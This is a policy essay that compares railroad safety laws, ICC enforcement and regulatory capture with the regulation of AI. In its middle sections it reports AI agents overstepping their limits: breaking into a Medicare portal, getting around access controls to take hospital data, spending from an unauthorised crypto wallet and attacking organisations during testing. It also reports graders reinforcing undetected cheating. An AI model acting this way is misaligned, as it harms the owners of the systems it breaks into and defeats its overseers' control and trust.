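Some railroads installed air brakes before the law required them. Better brakes let them run longer and faster trains, which offset part of the equipment's cost. Stanford University's *Corporate and Business Organization* reports that 75 to 80 percent of the Northern Pacific's freight cars had air brakes by 1891. Aldrich writes that the ICC's first accident statistics, published in 1889 and 1890, helped the campaign for safety equipment by showing how dangerous the work was.

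### What the Safety Appliance Act required

In March 1893 Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act, whose full title begins *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*. Its main rules were these:

- From January 1, 1898, a train in interstate traffic had to have enough cars with power brakes for the engineer to control its speed without help from brakemen.
- From the same date, every car had to have couplers that joined automatically on impact and that a worker could release without going between the cars.
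- From July 1, 1895, cars had to have secure handholds, and freight cars had to carry their couplers at a standard height. The American Railway Association had ninety days to choose the height. If it failed, the ICC would choose.
- A railroad that had fitted enough of its own cars with brakes could refuse cars without them from other lines.
- Each violation cost $100. A worker whom illegal equipment injured could sue even if he had known about it and stayed in the job.

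The Act described what a coupler had to do without naming a brand. It left a technical detail to the people who understood it, but set a deadline and had a public body ready to step in. The right to refuse other railroads' cars was also clever, because it let careful companies put pressure on careless ones.

Railroads that cared about safety could not have solved the coupler problem alone, because an automatic coupler helps only if the next car has a matching one. If half of all cars have automatic couplers and cars meet at random, both cars will have them in only a quarter of couplings. If 90 percent of cars have them, the figure is 81 percent. The last few railroads to comply therefore endangered other railroads' workers as well as their own.

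The Act let the ICC extend the deadline after a hearing, and the ICC extended it to January 1, 1900, and then to August 1 of that year. Enforcement was limited at first. The ICC had to report any violations it learned of to federal prosecutors, but it had no inspectors to look for them until Congress began paying for some around 1900.

Four days after the final deadline, a Southern Pacific brakeman named Johnson had to join a locomotive to a dining car at Promontory, Utah. PastPaperHero's *Johnson v. S. Pac. Co* explains that the locomotive had a Janney coupler and the car had a Miller hook. Each coupled automatically with its own kind but not with the other, so Johnson went between them and lost a hand. An appeals court ruled for the railroad, but the Supreme Court reversed in *Johnson v. Southern Pacific Company* (1904), holding that couplers had to work with the equipment they were actually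 joined to.

According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety*, the original Act covered only locomotives and cars actually moving interstate commerce. In 1903 Congress extended it to nearly all the equipment of interstate railroads and required power brakes on at least half the cars in a train. Congress also let the ICC raise that share, and the ICC later raised it to 75 and then 85 percent.

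### How much safer the work became

Aldrich gives death rates for trainmen, the workers who coupled cars and worked the brakes. The row for other causes below equals his totals minus the rates for coupling and braking.

| Deaths per 1,000 American trainmen | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 | Change, 1889 to 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling cars | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 | −55% |
| Falling from cars or hitting overhead obstructions | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 | −38% |
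| Other causes | 3.54 | 2.81 | 4.54 | +28% |
| All causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 | −14% |

Aldrich writes that risks to trainmen had fallen dramatically by 1900, which is true of the two dangers the Act addressed. A trainman's overall chance of being killed at work fell much less, and it rose after 1895. Business was slow in 1895 and booming in 1901, and crowded lines probably meant more collisions, which the new equipment could do little about.

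The Act doesn't deserve all the credit for the fall in coupling deaths either. More than half of the decline had happened by 1895, three years before the first deadline, partly because traffic was light and partly because many railroads were already changing their equipment. In Britain, where railroads kept their old couplings, the coupling death rate also fell, by about a fifth. But the American rate fell much faster and kept falling after 1895 while other dangers grew, so the new equipment almost certainly saved many lives. The Act probably helped mainly by forcing the slower railroads to finish changing their equipment.

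Congress passed more equipment rules after 1900, but Aldrich thinks they had little effect because they dealt with smaller risks. He gives more weight to a 1908 law that made it easier for railroad workers to sue. A death that had cost a railroad perhaps $200 now cost about $2,000, and death rates among railroad employees fell steadily after 1910. This roughly fits Galt's argument, since the companies became interested in safety once accidents were expensive.

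### Accident reports and boiler inspections

The ICC's early accident figures came from the railroads' annual reports, which gave totals but included little information about causes. In March 1901, Congress required interstate railroads to report every month, under oath, on all collisions and derailments and on accidents to passengers and to employees on duty. The reports had to give the cause and circumstances of each accident. The ICC published the results in a regular bulletin.

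A new law in 1910 also covered accidents that damaged only equipment or track. It let the ICC investigate serious accidents itself, summon witnesses and publish its conclusions. One *Report of the Director of the Bureau of Safety* (1923) concerns a derailment at Readville, Massachusetts, on September 11, 1923, that killed two employees and injured 49 people. ICC investigators worked with the state commission and finished their report by October 10.

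Both laws barred anyone from using a railroad's report as evidence against it in a lawsuit for damages over the accident, and the 1910 law protected the ICC's own report in the same way. Otherwise a company's lawyers would have told it to write as little as possible. An injured passenger could still sue, but had to prove the case with other evidence, such as witness testimony.

The boiler inspection law of 1911 went further. Each railroad wrote rules for inspecting its locomotive boilers, and the ICC could change the rules before approving them. The railroad then did the inspections and filed sworn reports. Fifty federal inspectors checked the work and could order an unsafe locomotive out of service.

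Boiler accidents killed 91 people in the year to June 1912 and 13 in the year to June 1915. The first figure was unusually high because one explosion, at San Antonio in March 1912, killed more than twenty people. Injuries are a better guide, and they fell by about half. Three years is a short period, but inspectors were finding and removing the kind of defect that caused these accidents, so the law probably accounts for a good part of the decline.

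### OpenAI's incidents and the Medicare portal

A derailment is easy to notice, but when an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) does something it should not, the only trace may be a log that nobody has read.

OpenAI began publishing such cases in 2026. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, set out a voluntary disclosure system and included six reports. By mid-October the company had listed 19 incidents. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI had not found or disclosed them until months later. In one June case, an agent got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model being tested made a purchase using a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it.

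The best-documented case is the breach of an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government gave to parliament. OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get into one agency's data, then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

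| Event | Date in 2026, Australian time | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | June 19 | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has a record of it | By August 12 | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | September 10 | 83 |
| Services Australia's security staff see the email | September 11 | 84 |
| They confirm the weakness in the portal | September 15 | 88 |
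| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | About September 19 | 92 |

OpenAI sent its email to an address meant for tips from the public. The company told the agency it had found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records, so the harm was small, but nobody in the Australian government knew about the weakness for twelve weeks, during which someone else might have used it. Officials then took nine days to tell the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

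A tight reporting deadline would have fixed only part of this. Under a 15-day deadline like California's, starting on August 12, OpenAI would have had to report by August 27, two weeks earlier than it did. Under a 72-hour deadline like New York's, it would have had to report 26 days earlier than it did. Neither deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently had not noticed the breach. It found the case in a review of billions of past agent runs. California's law probably wouldn't have covered the breach anyway, because it is aimed mainly at deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. It also requires a developer to tell the state, not the owner of the system its agent has broken into.

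Nobody knows how many cases like this there are. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes 21 cases from Anthropic's published safety documents, three from an OpenAI blog post and two that companies shared anonymously. METR warns that there may be much worse incidents that companies missed or did not report. The list also does not show that Anthropic's models behave worst, because a company that looks hard for incidents and publishes what it finds will appear more often than one that does neither.

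### Reporting rules worth copying

The 1901 law is a good starting point for AI because it required reports of collisions and derailments even when nobody got hurt. A similar rule could require a developer to report whenever an agent enters a computer system without permission, spends money without authorization, or disables its own monitoring. These events are fairly clear, and a company would not have to decide first whether one was potentially catastrophic. The regulator would receive many trivial reports, so minor cases could go into a monthly summary and serious ones could be due within a few days.

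The law would also need to require developers to look for incidents, which the railroad laws did not need to do. If the reporting deadline runs only from when a company discovers an incident, a company that never reads its logs never has to report anything. A developer should have to check its agents' activity within a set time, perhaps a few weeks, and keep the logs so that an examiner can repeat the search. It should also have to tell the owner of any system its agent breaks into, through a contact that somebody checks every day.

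Incident reports would be more useful if developers also reported how much their agents were used. Aldrich could compare 1889 with 1901 because he knew how many trainmen there were. If one developer finds 20 incidents after checking a billion agent runs and another finds two after checking ten million, the second developer's incident rate is ten times as high. The regulator would still have to check that both had searched equally well.

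The bar on using reports in damage suits is harder to transfer to AI. It would probably encourage companies to report more frankly, as it was meant to for railroads. But a passenger at Revere knew that a train had hit him and could find other witnesses, while the victim of an AI agent may have no evidence except what the developer holds. A sensible compromise would keep the report out of court but let victims demand the underlying logs. The regulator should still be able to act on the report.

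The ICC's power to investigate accidents would transfer well to an AI regulator. OpenAI's reports are useful, but OpenAI chooses what goes into them. An outside investigator could check whether OpenAI's explanation was right and warn other developers about the same fault.

### Why there is no coupler for AI yet

Congress could require automatic couplers because railroads had already tested them, everyone could see the injuries they prevented, and an inspector could walk along a train and count the couplers. AI developers have no comparable remedy for agents that ignore their instructions. Forlini reports that there is no known way to prevent this behavior completely. Training is part of the problem because developers often use another model to grade an agent's work, and if the grader rewards cheating it failed to detect, the agent becomes more likely to cheat. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI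 researcher, thinks this happened with OpenAI's agents. In the hospital data case, the automated grader did not consistently flag the behavior and marked some of the responses correct.

A law today that required one particular training method or monitoring program might be like an 1875 law requiring one particular coupler. It could force companies to spend money on something that worked badly and discourage them from looking for something better. The railroads also had more than seven years to comply with the 1893 Act, and AI developers will have replaced their current models many times in seven years.

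Some simpler precautions are more like brakes and couplers. After its incidents, OpenAI blocked models from using the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring to all of that activity. An inspector could check both precautions, and a regulator could reasonably require them of every large developer, while allowing a company to use another method that it could show worked at least as well. But these precautions would do little about the agents that customers use, which often need the internet to be useful.

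The boiler law is a better model for the rest. The developer would write its own inspection rules, the regulator would approve or change them, and examiners would check the work and could take a dangerous system out of service. This approach doesn't rely on a single remedy, and the rules can change as people learn more, but it requires inspectors who can recognize a dangerous system. No test of an AI model is nearly as reliable as the one for boilers, in which an inspector could fill the boiler with water, raise the pressure above its normal working level and look for leaks.

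## Enforcing orders against delay and court challenge

A federal boiler inspector could order an unsafe locomotive out of service, and the railroad had to stop using it. The ICC had no such power over rates when it started work in 1887. A railroad could ignore the commission's orders until a court told it to obey, which often took years. Congress fixed most of this between 1903 and 1910, but recent Supreme Court decisions have brought back some of the old obstacles for federal agencies that want to fine companies.

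### How Troy lost its case

In the early 1890s, railroads charged more to carry freight from the East to Troy, Alabama, than to Montgomery, about fifty miles away, although some of Montgomery's freight passed through Troy on the way. Troy's Board of Trade complained to the ICC in 1892.

The procedure Congress wrote into the 1887 Act looked simple. The ICC forwarded a complaint to the railroad, which could either make amends or answer in writing. If the complaint still seemed to have merit, the ICC investigated and wrote a report of its factual findings. If it found a violation, it sent the railroad the report and a notice to stop by a certain date. In 1893 the ICC ruled for Troy.

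A railroad that ignored the ICC's notice broke no court order and owed nothing for the delay. The ICC, or a shipper with an interest in the case, had to ask a federal court for an injunction ordering the railroad to comply. Only a company that defied the injunction risked a penalty, of up to $500 a day. An appeal did not suspend the injunction, so a railroad that wanted to delay had to do so before the judge issued one.

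Like the Illinois rate schedules, the ICC's findings were prima facie evidence in court, so the railroad had to rebut them. The legal scholar Thomas Merrill (2011) explains in *Article III, Agency Adjudication, and the Origins of the Appellate Review Model* that this worked against the commission, because judges reasoned that if the railroad could rebut the findings, it must be free to bring new evidence. A railroad could therefore say little at the ICC's hearing and save its best witnesses for the judge, and the ICC could lose a case because of facts it had never heard. The Supreme Court criticized this tactic in 1896 but did not forbid it.

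Troy lost in the trial court, on appeal and finally in the Supreme Court in November 1897, five years after it complained. Merrill cites the political scientist Stephen Skowronek, who found that the average ICC case took four years to reach a final judgment. By 1905 the Supreme Court had decided sixteen cases on the ICC's rate rulings, and the railroads had won all but one, according to the University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act*.

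This record makes the ICC look slightly weaker than it was, because railroads obeyed some orders without a fight and had good reason to contest the ones they expected courts to overturn. The ICC also won its 1894 case about reluctant witnesses, which did not concern rates. Still, four years of litigation and one win in sixteen cases would have discouraged a miller who was deciding whether to complain.

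### The two decisions of 1897

The Supreme Court also narrowed what the ICC could order in the Maximum Freight Rate case, *ICC v. Cincinnati, N.O. & Texas Pacific Ry. Co.*, decided in May 1897. The ICC had set maximum rates for freight from Cincinnati and Chicago to several southern cities. It had issued such orders for years, reasoning that its power to condemn a rate as too high included the power to decide what rate would be reasonable.

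Justice David Brewer rejected this theory. He wrote that courts could judge whether a past charge was reasonable, but that setting future charges was a legislative power, which Congress had never expressly given to the ICC. He did not oppose rate-setting by commissions. As a lower-court judge, he had upheld Iowa's commission law, in which the legislature expressly granted that power.

After this decision, if the ICC condemned a rate of 30 cents, the railroad could charge 29 cents and wait for someone to complain about the new rate. If each case took four years, lowering the rate by five cents would take twenty years.

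Troy's case, *ICC v. Alabama Midland Railway*, followed in November. The Act's rule on short and long trips applied only if Troy and Montgomery were in similar circumstances. Montgomery was on a river and had several competing railroads, and the Court held that such competition could make its circumstances different from Troy's. Since competition was the reason for most low long-distance rates, this exception covered most of the cases the rule was meant for. Justice John Marshall Harlan complained in dissent that the Court had gone far towards making the ICC "a useless body for all practical purposes".

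The Court's reading made some sense, because in the earlier example of the port and the river city, a strict rule would only have made the railroad give up the city's freight. But the decision removed most of the pressure on a railroad to show how much of the town's higher rate it needed.

In a case about Chattanooga and Nashville, the ICC accepted the railroads' argument that they had to charge less for the longer haul to Nashville or lose the traffic, but it believed that the Act forbade the lower charge anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court (1901) noted that its own later decisions had settled the question the other way. The justices heard the case in February 1900 but did not decide it until April 1901.

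### A commission modeled on a court

The judges' hostility is a little surprising, because Congress had tried to make the ICC acceptable to them. The political scientist Hiroshi Okayama argues that Senator Shelby Cullom and his allies redesigned it on the model of a court, whereas historians have usually described it as a copy of the state railroad commissions. Opponents had objected that, under the common law, only courts could decide disputes about private rights. Cullom responded by proposing a body that would hear both sides and publish findings but leave the final decision to the courts.

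The text of the 1887 Act supports Okayama's account. It required the ICC to keep its procedure close to that of the federal courts, let parties appear with lawyers, and paid commissioners in the same manner as judges. Presidents then appointed mostly lawyers, which fits Okayama's account at least as well as it fits Glock's comparison with a jury.

If Okayama is right, Congress deliberately gave the ICC weak enforcement powers as part of a bargain to get the Act passed. This made a careful ICC hearing mostly a waste of time if a judge was going to hold another one. But when the Supreme Court eventually decided to trust the ICC's findings, it helped that they came from public hearings with evidence and written reasons. An AI regulator that reached its conclusions in private would find it harder to earn the same trust.

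### What Congress repaired in 1903 and 1906

Congress dealt with rebates first. Before 1903, a prosecutor generally had to show that another shipper had paid more for a similar service, which meant finding two shippers and two sets of records. The Elkins Act of February 1903 made any departure from the published rate an offense in itself. It set fines of $1,000 to $20,000 for both the railroad that gave a rebate and the shipper who took it.

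The Elkins Act also let government lawyers, at the ICC's request, ask a court to stop a railroad from discriminating. They had already brought such a suit against the Missouri Pacific. In *Missouri Pacific Ry. Co. v. United States* (1903), decided less than three weeks after the Act passed, the Supreme Court held that the earlier law had given them no power to bring it.

Many railroads welcomed the Elkins Act because rebates cost them money and no company could safely stop paying them alone. The act did not address rates that were too high for all shippers.

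The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the ICC set a maximum rate after a complaint and a hearing. The order took effect automatically after at least thirty days, unless a court suspended it. A railroad that disobeyed could owe $5,000 for each offense, and each day counted as a new offense. But orders to pay a shipper money still needed a lawsuit to enforce them.

Merrill thinks historians have underrated the clause that made orders take effect by themselves. Hardly any senator opposed it. The senators argued for almost four months over how closely judges should review an order when a railroad asked them to stop it. One side wanted judges to step in only when a rate was so low that it violated the Constitution, while the other wanted them to decide afresh whether the rate was reasonable. Senator Isidor Rayner described the second kind of review as trying the case "as if no such body as the Interstate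 Commerce Commission had ever existed". President Theodore Roosevelt encouraged both sides, and the exhausted senators passed a bill that did not answer the question.

In 1907 the Supreme Court ruled that conflicting evidence was not a reason to overturn an ICC order, because the commission should decide how much weight each part of the evidence deserved. That case arose under the 1887 Act, with the same wording on the ICC's findings that had not helped Troy. The judges had changed their minds without any change in the text. Merrill attributes this to public anger and an implied threat that Congress would go further, which is plausible but hard to prove.

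*ICC v. Illinois Central* (1910) set out the new approach. The dispute was over how railroads should divide coal cars among mines when there weren't enough. Suppose a railroad has 100 cars for two equal mines and sends 40 to the first mine to fetch coal for its own engines. If it ignores those 40 and splits the other 60 equally, the first mine gets 70 cars and the second gets 30. The ICC ordered railroads to count the fuel cars, so that each mine would get 50.

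The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order by six votes to one, according to Ballotpedia's *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Illinois Central Railroad Company*. The Court said judges should ask whether an order violated the Constitution, whether Congress had given the ICC the power to issue it, and whether the ICC had used that power so unreasonably as to exceed it, but not whether the order was wise. By 1918 the Court was leaving questions of unfair discrimination to the ICC unless the ICC had acted without evidence or a hearing, violated the Constitution or otherwise abused its power.

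### Suspended increases and the Commerce Court

The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 let the ICC suspend a rate increase for up to ten months, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Under the old rule a railroad gained from every month of delay, but now it lost money until the case ended, so it wanted a quick decision. If the ICC hadn't decided after ten months, the new rate took effect, so the commission had a deadline too. Congress also removed the wording about similar circumstances that had caused Troy to lose its case.

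If the ICC suspended a rate increase that turned out to be justified, the railroad could never collect the revenue it lost during the suspension. Martin's complaint about the increases the ICC refused in 1911 shows how a cautious commission could use the power to suspend too freely.

The same Act created a Commerce Court to hear all challenges to ICC orders. Railroads had wanted a specialized court for years, and Roosevelt had opposed one. The case for it was reasonable, since judges who heard only railroad cases should have been faster and better informed. In its first year, the court reversed 20 of the 27 ICC decisions before it, according to Railway Age. The Supreme Court reversed four of the five Commerce Court decisions it reviewed. Five is a small sample, but the reversals suggest that the new judges were redoing the ICC's work just after the Supreme Court had told judges to stop.

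The Commerce Court also served railroads better than shippers. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Commerce Court could hear complaints only about orders the ICC had issued, so a railroad could challenge an order to cut its rates, but a shipper could not go there to challenge the ICC's rejection of its complaint. The same problem could arise with AI if a developer could sue over a restriction but nobody could sue over a regulator's failure to impose one.

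One of the judges, Robert Archbald, had meanwhile been seeking coal deals from railroads with cases before the court. The House impeached him in July 1912, and the Senate removed him the following January. According to the Federal Judicial Center, President Taft vetoed a first attempt to abolish the court, but Congress succeeded under President Wilson. The court closed on December 31, 1913, and three-judge panels of ordinary federal judges took over its work.

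### Who gains from waiting

Each of these repairs changed who had to go to court, who had to prove the case, or what happened in the meantime.

| | Order under the 1887 Act | Order under the Hepburn Act | Suspended increase under the Mann-Elkins Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to go to court | The ICC or a shipper | The railroad | The railroad, if the ICC rejects the increase |
| Who has to prove the case | The railroad has to rebut the ICC's findings, but can use new evidence | The railroad has to show that the order is unlawful | The railroad has to show the ICC that the increase is reasonable |
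| Rate in the meantime | The railroad's rate | The ICC's rate, unless a court suspends the order | The old rate, for up to ten months |

The rate a railroad could charge while the case was in court probably mattered most. Suppose the ICC ordered a railroad to cut its charge from $50 to $45 a carload on a route that carried 10,000 carloads a year. Under the 1887 Act, the railroad could fight the order for four years, lose, and still have collected an extra $200,000. If its lawyers cost $30,000, it came out $170,000 ahead. Shippers could sue for refunds, but few thought a lawsuit was worth the trouble.

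Under the Hepburn Act, a railroad that ignored an order for four years could owe $5,000 a day, or $7.3 million in total. It would therefore either obey or quickly seek an injunction before the order took effect. If a judge granted the injunction, enforcement would be delayed as it had been before the Act, which is why senators had cared so much about how judges would review orders.

Daily fines can also be so heavy that companies are afraid to challenge a law in court. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court struck down the penalties in a Minnesota railroad rate law for this reason. The Hepburn Act mostly avoided the problem by giving railroads time to sue before the fines began. A modern law with heavy daily fines would need to give companies the same opportunity.

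Delay benefits an AI developer much more than it did a railroad. Suppose a developer releases a new leading model every four months, and a regulator orders it to fix a weakness in one of them. If the case takes four years, as the average ICC case did, the developer will release twelve more models before the order becomes final. Even during a ten-month suspension, it would release two. An order about a single model could therefore be obsolete before a court reviewed it. A sensible order would cover the practice that caused the problem and apply to later models, much as a rate order covered every future carload.

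The rules on evidence should be easy to copy. A regulator could require a developer to hand over all its relevant test results at the hearing, and a court could refuse to consider anything the developer held back without good reason.

The burden of proof is harder to copy. A railroad could produce its wage bills to show that it needed a higher rate, but nobody can prove that a model will never do serious harm. If a law required such proof, the regulator could block any model. A law could fairly require the developer to prove something narrower, such as that it had run the required tests, that the model had stayed below a stated danger level, and that its safeguards had withstood a set number of attacks. In the meantime, a regulator with specific evidence of severe danger could be allowed to suspend the model briefly, perhaps for thirty days, with a judge's approval required for anything longer.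 This would sometimes keep a harmless model off the market for a month, which is a real harm but a much smaller one than releasing a dangerous model before the dispute is settled.

### When a fine is large enough

A fine discourages a company that cares only about money if

size of the fine × chance of having to pay it > gain from breaking the rule.

The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on companies that provide general-purpose models. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

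Suppose the company could earn an extra €200 million by skipping a required safety assessment and releasing a model early. If it thinks it has a 20 percent chance of paying the maximum fine, its expected fine is €120 million, and it still gains €80 million on average. The fine would deter it only if it thought the chance of paying was more than one in three.

Delay weakens the fine further. If the company can earn 10 percent a year on its money and expects to pay only after four years of litigation, a €600 million fine is equivalent to paying about €410 million now. The chance of paying would then have to be nearly one in two for the fine to deter the violation. Charging interest from the date of the violation would fix this part of the problem.

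A legislature can deter violations by raising the fine or the chance that violators will pay it. Raising the fine costs the government less because it doesn't require more inspectors, but judges are often reluctant to approve enormous fines. In 1907 a federal judge fined Standard Oil of Indiana $29,240,000 under the Elkins Act, the maximum of $20,000 for each of 1,462 carloads. An appeals court threw out the fine the next year, partly because the judge had treated every carload as a separate crime, and the company won the retrial and paid nothing.

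Courts can also take away the profit. JURIST's *US Supreme Court clarifies agency powers in pair of new rulings* (2026) describes the case of Ongkaruck Sripetch, a penny-stock trader from whom the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sought $4.1 million. Sripetch argued that the agency had not shown that his victims lost money. The Supreme Court held that the amount owed depends on the wrongdoer's gain, whatever the victims lost. This could be useful for AI, where a reckless release may earn a lot without hurting anyone. But this remedy is too weak by itself. If the company in the example had a 20 percent chance of having to return its €200 million, it would still keep €160 million on average. A judge would also have trouble working out how much of a model's revenue came from skipping the assessment.

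Besides fines, companies care about their reputation, what their own engineers think of them, and being able to sell. If a company made a quarter of its turnover in the European Union, a six-week ban on selling there would cost it about as much in revenue as the maximum fine. The European Commission's power to restrict a model's sale may therefore worry a large developer more than its power to fine.

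### Europe's first cases

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and two incidents from that summer have given it the first serious chance to use that power. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations.

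In October the Commission asked both companies for more information, including whether the breaches had affected anyone in the EU. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) first reported this. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. It had not fined either company or formally accused either of anything.

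The companies' best defense may be that the AI Act does not apply, since it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers were disputing how far the Act reached. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The dispute resembles the Maximum Freight Rate case, where the ICC had a sensible reason to want a power that the statute did not clearly give it. Lawmakers elsewhere can avoid this problem by stating that their rules cover testing and internal use.

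In other respects the European system is closer to the Hepburn Act than to the Act of 1887. The Commission's decisions bind a company without a court's help. The company has to bring the challenge, and its appeal does not automatically suspend the decision. But European cases can still take more than a decade. The Commission opened an antitrust investigation of Google's shopping search in 2010 and fined the company €2.4 billion in 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine only in 2024.

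### What an American regulator could do

Two Supreme Court decisions from June 2024 limit any new federal regulator. The first, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, concerned a federal fisheries agency that made some herring boats pay up to about $710 a day for the observers they had to carry. The statute clearly allowed observers but did not specify whether herring boats had to pay for them. For forty years, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court ended that rule and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

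An AI law could easily run into the same trouble. If it let a regulator require independent evaluators without specifying who pays them, a developer could bring almost the same case. Judges would decide what a phrase like "substantially similar circumstances" means, as they did in 1897.

*Loper Bright* does not return agencies all the way to the ICC's position in 1897, though. Judges still generally accept an agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, so a developer could not normally get a new trial on whether a model had helped testers plan a cyberattack. Congress can also expressly give an agency discretion. A law that directed the regulator to define "frontier model" and revise the definition as technology changed would be much safer in court than one that used the term without giving the regulator that authority.

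In *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the SEC had fined a hedge fund manager for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury, because the fine was meant to punish him and the charge was close to the common-law claim of fraud.

The Court explained the limits of that ruling on June 4, 2026. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered four phone companies to pay a total of about $196 million for failing to protect customers' location data. The justices upheld the FCC's procedure by eight votes to one, but only because its orders were not binding. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that a company can refuse to pay and wait for the Justice Department to sue, which it must do within five years. The government must then prove the whole case to a jury. Until the government wins, the company owes no interest or penalty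 for waiting, and the FCC cannot hold the unpaid fine against it. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Finding Jarkesy’s Limit* also stresses that the statute expressly promised a jury trial before the government could collect.

The FCC's procedure for fines looks a lot like the ICC's 1887 procedure, but it is worse for the agency in one way, because the ICC's findings counted as evidence in court, while the FCC's have no effect at the trial. The Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may refuse to pay now that they know they can. Some will still pay to avoid the expense and bad publicity of a trial, but a large AI developer could withstand both.

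Congress would be unwise to build a whole AI enforcement system on an exception to *Jarkesy*, because the justices said in that case that they would treat such exceptions with care. An AI regulator might argue that it qualifies for one, since the Court has let agencies impose penalties under new safety rules that had no common-law equivalent, and a rule about testing models for cyberattack skills is not much like fraud. The state AI laws avoid the problem because attorneys general have to sue for penalties under them.

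*Jarkesy* is a smaller obstacle to orders that do not demand money. Courts have historically issued injunctions without a jury, so Congress could probably still let an agency order a developer to run a test or delay a release. Some current bills would instead require the government to get a court order first, so the regulator would again bear the burden of delay.

The Hepburn Act is still a workable model. Under it, an ICC order bound a railroad without a lawsuit, but the government had to sue to collect the fine of $5,000 for each day the railroad disobeyed. An AI law could likewise make a safety order take effect within days, let the developer ask a judge to suspend it, and have a jury decide later whether the developer owed a daily fine for disobeying it. Congress should also let the regulator's own lawyers bring that case. Otherwise the Justice Department could decide not to sue because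 it has other priorities, and the developer would never have to pay.

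## Keeping the regulated industry from controlling the regulator

A regulator's power to fine a company or suspend its product does little if the company can influence the officials who decide whether to use that power. Railroads and utilities tried to influence their regulators by giving them money or favors, helping friends get into office, controlling the information regulators relied on, offering them jobs later, and helping to write the laws they applied. A rule that blocks one of these methods often leaves the others open.

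### Free passes

The free pass was the favor railroads gave most widely. Parsons (1906) put a chapter on passes and politics near the front of his book on railroad favoritism, ahead of freight rates. A pass cost the railroad almost nothing, because the train was running anyway and usually had an empty seat, but it could save the holder a lot of money. At three cents a mile, a legislator who lived 150 miles from the capital and made twenty weekend round trips home would have paid $180 in fares, more than a third of what an average American worker earned in a year around 1900. The railroad did not need to ask for a particular vote in return, because it renewed the pass every year and everyone knew it could stop.

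California's constitution of 1879 barred railroads from giving free passes to state officials, and an official who accepted one would lose his office. It exempted railroad commissioners, who presumably needed to travel for their work. The Hepburn Act banned most interstate passes from January 1907. Railroads could still give them to their own employees, ministers of religion and a few other groups. A railroad that gave a pass to anyone else, and the passenger who used it, each faced a penalty of up to $2,000. The rule was fairly easy to enforce because passengers had to show their passes to a conductor.

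AI evaluators have the same problem as California's commissioners. The nonprofit METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access to models and free computing credits. It could hardly test the models without them, but a developer can withdraw this help from a tester whose findings it dislikes. If a law gave approved testers a right to access, developers would have to provide it whether or not they liked the findings.

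### California's elected commission

California tried to keep its railroad commission honest by having voters elect it. Each of three districts chose one commissioner for a four-year term, and the constitution gave the commission full power to set railroad rates. The commission did little to restrain the Southern Pacific, even though its legal powers were among the strongest in the country. The railroad dominated the state's politics until 1910, according to History News Network's *Why Did California Adopt the Recall?* In 1883 a legislative committee accused two of the first three commissioners of serving the railroad. The third, George Stoneman, had usually opposed it, and voters had just elected him governor.

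The railroad's customers were also divided. City merchants wanted low rates on carloads from the East, while local manufacturers wanted high rates to keep eastern goods out. Farmers cared more about the cost of sending crops east. The Southern Pacific could win over some customers with special rates, and the rest had trouble agreeing on what to demand.

Hiram Johnson won the governorship in 1910 by promising to get the railroad out of politics. In October 1911, nearly 64 percent of voters approved an amendment that replaced the three elected railroad commissioners with five appointed by the governor and lengthened their terms from four years to six (Ballotpedia, *California Proposition 16, Railroad Commission Amendment (October 1911)*). That December, the State of California gave the commission a new law, the *Public Utilities Act* (1911), which covered public utilities in general.

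Public anger probably did more to free the commission from the railroad's control than the switch from electing commissioners to appointing them. Voters elected a new commission in November 1910, before the amendment that made the switch, and its leader, John Eshleman, was ready to take on the railroad before the amendment passed. But appointment also lets a company gain influence through a friendly governor, where it once had to win district elections. The longer terms gave some protection against this, since a commissioner could stay in office after the governor who appointed him had left.

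### Past employers, future employers and the facts

Massachusetts barred railroad employees and stockholders from its board in 1869, and Congress did the same for the ICC in 1887. These rules covered a commissioner's interests while he was in office, but not his earlier or later jobs.

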